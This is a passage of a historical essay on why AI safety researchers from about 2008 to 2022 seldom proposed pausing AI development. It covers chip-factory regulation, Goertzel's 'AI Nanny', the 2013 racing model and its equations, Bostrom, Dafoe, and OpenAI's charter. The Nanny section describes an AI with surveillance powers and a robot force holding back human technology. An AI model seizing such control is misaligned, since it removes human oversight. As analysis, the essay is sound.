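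The essayist Gwern Branwen made a more careful argument the same year in *Slowing Moore’s Law*. Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to become more powerful and cheaper. Branwen was thinking mainly of brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, though the essay covers other AI software as well. The argument goes:

1. Brain emulation needs enormous computing power.
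2. Computers will become that powerful only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law depends on mass production in ever more advanced chip factories.
4. These factories are expensive, and governments could shut them down, though terrorists could not.
5. So worldwide regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation.

The factories were also few and hard to build in secret. This directly addresses Yudkowsky's fear that computers would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI. If a handful of factories drive that improvement, inspectors could check them under a treaty.

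The essay drew 89 comments on LessWrong. One critic predicted that the big manufacturers would never agree to stop and that China would go ahead alone. The reply was that experts had once expected nearly every country to acquire nuclear weapons and had been badly wrong, and that an advanced chip factory is harder to build than a bomb. Others pointed out that better computers help people find medicines and save energy. Branwen accepted this and agreed that slower chips would also affect other threats to humanity, but the essay covered only whether the factories were vulnerable and whether that mattered for emulation. It analyzed how someone could slow AI but did not campaign for doing so.

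In 2012, Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, proposed a delay enforced by an AI. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to powerful surveillance systems and in control of a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threaten humanity, including more advanced AI, and would help abolish disease and poverty. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had time to design properly.

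Goertzel's plan has the purpose of a pause, but somebody has to build an AGI before the pause can begin. He and a co-author recognised several difficulties, including that the nanny would have to come to power ethically, that it might behave unpredictably, and that a machine that improves itself without limit might be easier to build than one that stays only slightly cleverer than people. The plan resembles the pivotal act that MIRI later had in mind, but with a time limit. Goertzel asked in his title whether humanity *should* build such a thing, which puts the proposal somewhere between analysis and advocacy.

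### The 2013 survey

Sotala (2013) announced *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the first comprehensive survey of what people had said about the danger and what to do about it, including the arguments for and against delay. MIRI published it as an 82-page technical report with more than 250 references, and a journal version followed. Muehlhauser helped extensively, and Shulman, Dai, Branwen, Goertzel and Berglas gave comments, so most of the people in the field who had raised the idea of delay knew of the survey.

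Sotala and Yampolskiy treat regulation and relinquishment separately. Some of the proposals they discuss under regulation are close to a pause:

- The judge Richard Posner wanted a law that would send research projects in dangerous areas to a federal board, which could forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also thought, however, that dedicated work on the danger from AGI could wait.
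- Yampolskiy and a co-author proposed review boards for AGI research like those that oversee medical experiments, with powers running from supervision and limits on funding to partial or complete bans.
- Grant Wilson, a lawyer, made what the survey's authors considered possibly the most detailed proposal. Under a new international treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other research. If so, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily.

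Wilson's proposed treaty is close to what is now called a conditional pause. States would impose a temporary ban when experts called for one. He also wanted bodies to oversee researchers and scientific publications.

Sotala and Yampolskiy raise many objections to regulation. It has to work everywhere, since a single country that refuses to cooperate might cause a catastrophe. Whoever builds AGI first could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so restraint by one country may encourage others to hurry. A law could not draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI. Developers who think the danger is exaggerated will follow the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. Most academics at the time did not take the risk seriously, so governments were unlikely to act soon.

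The economist James Miller worried that a country that believed it was losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to stop the winner. He thought every country would want to avoid this, but most might sign a treaty and then cheat because AGI research is easy to hide. Goertzel and his co-author expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They thought full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

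Sotala and Yampolskiy disputed some objections to regulation. They noted that even modest surveillance might detect secret research, since cutting-edge work tends to need large investments. They also noted that countries had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and called an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. They were "generally supportive of regulation", though they did not know what form would work best.

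They were much more critical of relinquishment. Besides Butler, Joy and Berglas, they cite Weng and colleagues, who considered banning AGI permanently or until people could handle conflicts between human and robot values. They also discuss the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who focused on genetic engineering but wanted AGI research to stop as well. McKibben offered precedents: China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries had more recently abandoned the pesticide DDT, ozone-damaging CFCs, and genetically modified crops.

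The survey responds to each of these precedents for giving up a technology. Two did not last, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. American farmers widely grow genetically modified crops. The survey also cites two objections from the sociologist James Hughes. He argued that a country that outlaws a technology merely sends it abroad. He also argued that biological weapons are a poor precedent because governments gave up the weapons but kept the peaceful research, whereas safe and dangerous work on AGI cannot be separated so neatly.

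Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not "a viable class of proposals". They wrote that nobody had ever given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good", and they saw no theoretical reason to expect anyone to do so in future.

The paper counted Japan's ban on firearms and China's retreat from the sea against relinquishment only because they ended. But Japan largely did without firearms for a very long time, and China's retreat lasted for centuries, so both are encouraging as evidence about a pause of twenty or fifty years. They don't prove much, because neither case involved a competitor racing to build something that could end the world.

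The survey covers several versions of a temporary halt but never discusses the idea separately. Under regulation, it lists Wilson's temporary prohibition. Under relinquishment, it lists the ban that Weng and colleagues would lift once solutions existed. It includes Goertzel's AI nanny among the designs for safe AI. The authors thought the nanny had "promise" but were unsure that anybody could make it work.

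For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended regulation, improving human abilities (above all by copying minds onto computers), confining AGIs, oracle AI, and giving AIs motives that make them easier to control. Their main long-term hope was machines that learn human values, with human-like designs as a second choice. They agreed with writers who considered funding for research on safe AGI "the primary solution". They gave regulation a supporting role and admitted that practical obstacles might make it infeasible.

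### Muehlhauser's near miss

On 27 September 2013, Muehlhauser published a post about whether making humans more intelligent would improve the chances of building Friendly AI. It came closer to arguing for a slowdown than almost anything else a leader of the field wrote in those years.

Muehlhauser supposed that within a couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four stable conditions: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, human extinction from some other cause, or a world government powerful enough to prevent anyone from developing AGI. He then asked what a reader who wanted Friendly AI should do, and listed solving the technical problems, researching strategy, improving human intelligence, developing accurate brain emulation before AGI, improving political and scientific institutions, expanding the communities that cared about the problem, and "other stuff".

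He thought that people of high but ordinary intelligence could work out how to build Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they were not in a "death race" with the strictly easier problem of building an unfriendly one. He also leaned, "sadly", towards thinking that slower economic growth would give the world a better chance. He recalled reading some economic news with glee, then realising that it was bad news by his own theory.

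He gave all the premises of an argument for a pause: the work needs many decades, a race would not leave enough time, slower progress is probably safer, and a strong enough authority could hold AGI back. Yet his list included no effort to slow AI down. The nearest item was improving institutions so that the world would handle AGI wisely. That might have led to a slowdown, but his examples were measures such as prediction markets. The omission is partly explained by his asking the reader to suppose that they "totally prefer" Friendly AI, which made a government that prevents AGI an outcome to avoid. He did not consider having a government or a treaty prevent AGI for a century while people worked on Friendly AI.

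He described the post as a quick sketch, so the omission does not prove that he had never thought of a pause. But it does suggest that slowing AI did not come readily to mind, even for someone who had just concluded that slower was better.

### Tomasik's second choice

Brian Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk) appeared in December 2013, and he revised it until early 2016. Tomasik expected governments to take control of AI eventually, because no powerful military would leave it in private hands for long. He argued that hostility between countries would then raise the danger, because teams in a race skimp on safety and a country that builds AI as a weapon is unlikely to give it values that include the interests of enemy countries.

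He wanted research on how to avoid such a race, better international institutions, stronger treaties against the spread of weapons, and better ways to check that countries keep their promises. In the long run he hoped for some form of world government. He mentioned moratoria only in passing, as something governments might impose on private developers after recognising the problem. He thought a race between governments might be better than one between a dozen companies, since two states at least have some chance of reaching a deal.

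Tomasik acknowledged evidence against his view. He quoted the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to make. He also recounted a story from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military might try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. But Tomasik also cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as evidence for his view.

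His best argument was that if governments thought about the problem decades before strong AI became feasible, they would have time to negotiate before falling far behind and would be less likely to panic. Most AI research was still public, so a country lost little by waiting. Like Joy's remark about Pugwash, this is a reason to start before there is a race.

But Tomasik suspected that technical research like MIRI's was more valuable. He suggested international cooperation mainly as a more mainstream cause for effective altruists who did not want to give money to MIRI. One reader who replied to Dai argues that the Center on Long-Term Risk essay is only about cooperation in general, with lower AI risk as a welcome side effect. Tomasik does analyze arms control for AI specifically, but the reader is right that he never asks anyone to stop developing AI.

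### From 2013 to 2021

The same reader believes that MIRI first expressed support for a pause in a 2017 internal memo, which set out what would make an AGI project "operationally adequate". The memo is weak evidence of such support. The reader describes it as a criticism of how Open Philanthropy and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky dealt with AI companies. It also fits the build-first strategy at least as well, because a standard for running an AGI project well is most useful to people who expect somebody to run one, although someone might conclude that no project should go ahead if no existing one meets the standard. And because the memo was internal, it could not have served as public advocacy.

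Joy wanted to act early because a race is very hard to end once it has begun, so the objection that there was little to pause before anyone was racing would not have persuaded him.

The historian Michael Bess made a fuller case from outside the field in *Wisdom at the Brink* (Bess 2018), a book in draft. He argued that humanity should not build superintelligent machines unless somebody can show that they will be reliably stable and obedient. Until then, countries should keep postponing them, indefinitely if necessary. He also wanted preventing a sudden jump to superintelligence to be among humanity's main goals for the century, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Global institutions would enforce the postponement, growing gradually from closer cooperation between regulators into a system of collective security. In one of the book's fictional scenes, that system stops a rogue government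 from building a superintelligence in 2109.

Bess thought history gave little reason to rely on such restraint, and he wrote a chapter on how to live with superintelligent machines if restraint failed. He also admired OpenAI's promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and compared it to doctors adopting the Hippocratic oath. Still, he advocated a pause with a clear condition for ending it, four years before the end of Dai's period of unity.

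Neither Dai nor the readers who replied mentioned Bess, Joy, Berglas or Wilson, although Joy's essay was famous and the survey Dai had commented on describes the proposals of Joy, Berglas and Wilson. They may have forgotten the proposals after more than a decade, and Dai may have been thinking only of the field's own members. Even so, people in the field evidently remembered little of these proposals. They had read them, or read about them, and decided they would not work.

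The last case before 2022 is the anonymous questioner whom one of those readers remembered. In a November 2021 discussion, this person asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or from social difficulties. Yudkowsky said technical ones, and argued that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner said this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

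## How far did research on international coordination go?

From 2013 on, a small but growing number of researchers studied how companies and countries might cooperate over advanced AI. Their work is the strongest evidence against Dai's view that the field didn't bother with coordination. But nearly all of it was about how rivals could build AI more carefully, and only a few passages dealt with an agreement not to build it.

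### The racing model

In October 2013, two months before Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute published a mathematical model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, so every team would want to finish first, and that a team could gain speed by skimping on precautions. Shulman worked on the paper while at MIRI (MIRI, *New Paper*), so two of the field's main organisations contributed to it.

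In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team finishes.

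A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and the most reckless one wins.

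Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

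*s* = μ/(*en*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses perfect safety.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. The most capable team still wins, and the chance of disaster is

1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ is less than *k*, and

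*k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap between the two most capable teams. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, again up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is

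1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is less than *e*, and

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 if it knows neither capability, and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, *k* is 2 and the chance of disaster is 4/(3 × 4), or one third. If they know both capabilities, and these are 1.5 and 1.1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, 0.4, and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The other team could match the leader only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can choose perfect safety. The average risk over all gaps is 5/12, or about 42%.

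Changing the number of teams and the enmity, while keeping μ at 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. For instance, going from two teams to five at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6 lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

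Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', since a leader who knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for recklessness. They also mentioned agreements that would let teams move away from the model's equilibrium. These measures would make building AI safer, but the model cannot represent a pause, because no team can decline to build and one always wins. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI perfectly safe by accepting a lower score. The main reason for wanting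 a pause is that this assumption may be false, since nobody may yet know how to make a superintelligence safe at all.

The information result also poses a problem for treaties, because inspectors who check compliance reveal how close each country is to success. But Armstrong and colleagues noted in a footnote that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. Openness looks less harmful in later models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when countries learn about each other, they may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing how fast to advance, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace. Racers may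 do better without information about each other when deciding how much safety to sacrifice, but parties trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what the others are doing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants responded to what their opponent had just done. These results support the basic mechanism of the 2013 model, though people playing a simplified game have much less at stake than a company or a government.

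### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom summarizes the racing model in a chapter on strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the same chapter, he asks whether AI should arrive sooner or later, a question the model leaves out.

Bostrom started from an objection scientists often raise to blocking research: if a technology is possible, somebody will develop it anyway. He observed that they almost never use this reasoning to turn down extra funding, though it would make the funding equally pointless. Still, he took the idea behind the objection seriously. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He had put the conjecture forward in several publications, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture*.

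Bostrom denied that this makes it futile to try to influence technology. Technological development might cease. Even if it continues, funding and policy can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and all three matter. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who in 2006 treated a halt as worthless if it must eventually fail. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development follows from this reasoning. He wrote that people should "retard" dangerous technologies as well as accelerate protective ones.

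Bostrom then applied this to superintelligence. One argument for speed, which Yudkowsky had made, was that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. But the order in which the two arrive matters more than the date, and he saw strong reasons to think that superintelligence would become much less risky over several decades. Most of the best ideas for controlling it were only about ten years old, and if the problem was very hard, researchers might keep making progress for a century or more.

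To weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the benefits, Bostrom distinguished between "state risks" and "step risks". A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows with the time humanity remains exposed to it. A step risk comes from a transition, and hurrying doesn't necessarily reduce it, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thought state risks were fairly low at the time, so delaying technological development by a decade would add very little danger and might leave humanity much better prepared for superintelligence.

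These are most of the premises of an argument for a pause, from the field's most widely read book. But Bostrom was discussing an imaginary lever that could slow the whole of history, and he was much more cautious about real ones. He concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because it would leave less time to solve the control problem, encourage crude methods that are harder to control, and make a sudden takeoff more likely. But he added that hardware progress seemed difficult to influence much, and that people should probably concentrate on something else. Branwen's essay on chip factories had offered a reason to doubt that hardware was so difficult to influence two years before Bostrom's book.

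Bostrom also described, without endorsing, an argument for starting to build a technology as soon as possible even if it is extremely dangerous. According to this argument, society will prepare for the danger only when it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only after a large research effort has begun. An effort that begins early starts with less knowledge and takes longer to succeed, so it leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom found an example of this argument in the writings of Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology.

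Bostrom's own proposals were mostly about collaboration. He argued that fear of a rival is enough to start a race. The Allies, for example, probably built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. He thought collaboration would reduce haste, leave more resources for safety, make violent conflict less likely, help projects share ideas about control, and spread the benefits more widely. He also expected wide sharing to appeal to self-interest, because there is more than one galaxy for every living person and most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a tiny chance of owning everything.

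Bostrom considered a project in which countries would build superintelligence together. It would resemble CERN, the international particle physics laboratory, but be far more secretive, and its scientists might have to live in isolation. He saw a reason to begin early, because countries could all agree to share the benefits while nobody knew who would win. But he thought a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to arrange before more people took superintelligence seriously, and that it might speed up progress. For the time being he suggested only a moral norm, the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by adopting a "windfall clause", a promise to distribute any profits above some enormous sum to everyone.

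When a LessWrong reading group reached these pages in 2015, it published a response by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. In *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage doubted that the simple racing model fits reality, since safety and capability might go together if, for example, customers prefer careful companies or useful AI has to work closely with people. He also thought that a highly secretive international project made less sense if developing AI would take a long, gradual effort. One member of the group replied that cases where incentives already favour safety need less attention, because policy changes matter most in the other cases. Neither of them raised the possibility of not building advanced AI.

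### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and the OpenAI charter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people, including many leading AI scientists, signed an open letter that came out of the meeting. They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that it should do what people want and be good for society. They did not ask anyone to slow down. The letter presented safety work as a normal part of AI research, which is probably one reason so many AI researchers were willing to sign.

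That July, the same institute published a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Prominent AI researchers signed that one too. The institute and many of its supporters were therefore willing to call for a ban on a military use of AI, but they did not call for one on superintelligence, which some of them considered a danger to all of humanity.

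The institute held another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Participants endorsed 23 principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, as Armstrong and colleagues had recommended. Another closely follows Bostrom's common good principle. Both principles concern how people should develop AI, on the assumption that development will continue.

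OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without enough time for precautions.

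In the racing model, this promise removes one team and reduces enmity, so it should make the race safer. But it does nothing to prevent AGI, since the other project continues with OpenAI's help. The promise also covers only safety-conscious projects, so OpenAI could keep racing against a reckless leader, which is the most dangerous case. OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to later case-by-case agreements.

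The charter also commits OpenAI to trying to build AGI itself. OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A company could follow this reasoning and speed up the race for years before the clause required it to drop out. OpenAI did expect to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons. Bostrom had warned in 2017 that sharing code and scientific results could make a race closer and push competitors to accept more risk.

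OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as one of the features that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles no longer mentions stepping aside, according to Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026). Instead, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer than the clause but closer to a pause, because everyone might have to wait.

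Researchers inside and outside the companies took up the same theme, aiming to make development safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) proposed four strategies for companies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and rewarding higher safety standards. *To regulate or not* (2019) modelled a race over many rounds, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly than careless ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the 2013 model to Bostrom's idea of sharing profits. A company that receives part of its rival's winnings has less to lose by coming second, which amounts to lower enmity in the model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that teams may cut corners even when they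 fully understand the danger, and recommends reducing their incentives to do so.

### Dafoe's research agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe went further into international politics in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a section on avoiding a race or ending one already under way, he ranked possible solutions by how formal they were, from unwritten norms through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions.

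Dafoe guessed that countries would be more likely to cooperate if:

1. they all saw a strong interest in an agreement;
2. they already trusted one another;
3. they could agree on what compliance meant;
4. they could check compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
5. a country would not suffer much if another one cheated;
6. countries had little else to gain by cheating.

He thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four conditions, but could do unusually well on shared interest if countries came to see that racing might destroy them and that cooperation would bring huge benefits. He also thought that China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, and that researchers might invent better ways to check compliance. He wanted them to start designing possible agreements at once.

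Dafoe described four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The next would also check whether countries followed them and authorise sanctions against those that didn't, much as the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their own areas. A stronger body would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on strategically important AI, much like the control over dangerous nuclear materials that American planners wanted to give an international authority in 1946. Dafoe asked what could be learned from the failure of that plan and from the success of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He also asked how such a powerful body could avoid becoming totalitarian.

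Coordination through a body of this last kind would stop everybody else from building advanced AI, but the body would develop AI itself. Much of Dafoe's agenda consists of questions for other people to answer, but anyone designing a pause in 2018 could have found a usable list of the main obstacles in it.

### Bostrom and Ord on holding back

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thought that giving up technological progress in general was unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that limiting particular dangerous lines of research might help protect against black balls.

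Other protections included far more effective global governance and policing. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload recordings for computers to analyse immediately. An officer at a monitoring station sees a recording only if a computer flags it as suspicious, and can then send in the police.

This paper is about preventing people from building things, but Bostrom was mainly concerned with technologies cheap enough for a small group to use for mass destruction, and AI was not his central case. The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on that assumption. Banning something anyone can make at home requires watching everyone, whereas banning something that needs huge computing centres might only require watching the centres. A reader who missed this difference would greatly overestimate how much a pause on AI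 would restrict freedom.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and early leader of effective altruism, estimated a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, higher than his estimate for any other single danger. Yet he did not call for a moratorium on AI. He thought that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom, and that a prudent species would develop technology more slowly while its wisdom caught up. But he believed that giving up further technology for good would throw away humanity's potential. Because preventing a risky technology might be too difficult, he preferred to speed up protective ones. For AI, he recommended alignment research, international collaboration on safety, and work on governance options.

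Ord also proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which people would think carefully about what future they wanted before doing anything irreversible. It would begin only after humanity had reached "existential security", with every existential risk low and likely to stay low. The danger from AI would already have to be under control, either because somebody had built AGI safely or because nobody had built it. Ord did not say that AGI had to remain unbuilt, although some readers have understood the long reflection as a proposal to postpone it.

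### Paying a rival not to race

By July 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI had drafted *The IAEA Solution*, a paper whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can get help with civilian nuclear power in return. The paper is about a similar bargain rather than the design of a new agency. In its model, the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

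The model addresses the old objections that nobody could enforce an agreement and that countries would cheat. If the leader promised money, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the other country would expect this and refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the other country stays close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also found that such a bargain does not require perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a country far behind has no way to threaten the leader, and one close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

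This carefully worked-out agreement commits only one side not to build AI. The leader keeps developing it, with less pressure to hurry. A coordinated pause would have to restrain both sides.

### Analysis without advocacy

Cooperation to make AI development safer reached the top of the four-level scale. Researchers mentioned and analysed it, the participants at Asilomar publicly endorsed it, and by the late 2010s it had its own institutes, staff and grants. An agreement to stop development reached only the second level, analysis. Dafoe listed the conditions for enforcing one, Bostrom explained why a delay might be worth having, and Stafford and Trager showed how one country might persuade another to hold back. None of them asked governments to arrange a pause or worked out how long one should last, what should trigger it or what would allow development to resume. Grant Wilson's proposed treaty,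 which included temporary bans when experts saw enough reason for concern, was more specific and came before most of these works.

Dai's critics are right that the field made some preparations that would help with a pause. By 2022 many respected scientists had said publicly that the dangers of AI deserved attention, and a few dozen researchers knew something about treaties and verification. But they had spent far more effort on how to make the race to build AI safe than on whether it could be stopped. In August 2022, four months after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", an essay on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, still asked whether delaying or giving up powerful but risky technologies would be viable, and called the merits of doing so "a crucial consideration".

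## Did beliefs about the technology make a pause look impossible?

People who wanted to prevent a catastrophe might have ignored a pause because they sincerely believed that no agreement could hold back the kind of AI they expected. One reader replying to Dai thinks that a few such assumptions "pretty easily explain" the field's unity. Dates can help test this explanation. If a forecast led people to adopt the build-first strategy, those who gave up the forecast, or never held it, should have been more willing to consider a pause.

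### A mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky expected AGI to depend much more on a few deep insights than on powerful machines. He defended this view against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in late 2008 in blog posts that MIRI republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He suspected that somebody could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, though he admitted that this was a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it". He thought evolution had designed the brain badly, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor of the time performed two billion steps.

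Conversely, he thought that no amount of hardware would make a bad design work. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky described the scenario he had in mind as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find some new insights, combine them with published research, and work privately until it had an AI that could reprogram itself. Government projects did not worry him much, because he thought that AI needed a few excellent researchers with freedom to explore, and that governments were bad at providing this.

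If he was right, a pause was close to hopeless, because inspectors could not search every place where someone might build AGI. One of Dai's readers wrote that if building AGI were as easy as running a drug cartel, humanity could never prevent it and could only try to make sure a good group built it first.

Hanson disagreed about where innovation comes from. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, yet his team never raced ahead of the world, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community. An AI industry that worked this way would be much easier for governments to see and regulate. But Hanson also thought that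 a single AI was unlikely to take over the world, so he had little reason to want a pause. His opponent in the debate saw much more danger but expected it to be invisible.

On the cost of building AI, events have gone against Yudkowsky. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A good desktop computer of 2008 could perform perhaps 10¹¹ a second, so it would have needed

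2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about six million years.

OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. In January 2025 the company and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts of power. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

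This is why current treaty proposals, including the one from MIRI's governance researchers, rely on monitoring chips and data centres. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a few factories, visit the buildings that house them, and look for hidden sites in satellite images and electricity records. If AI had developed as people expected in 2008, inspectors would have had no such hardware to count.

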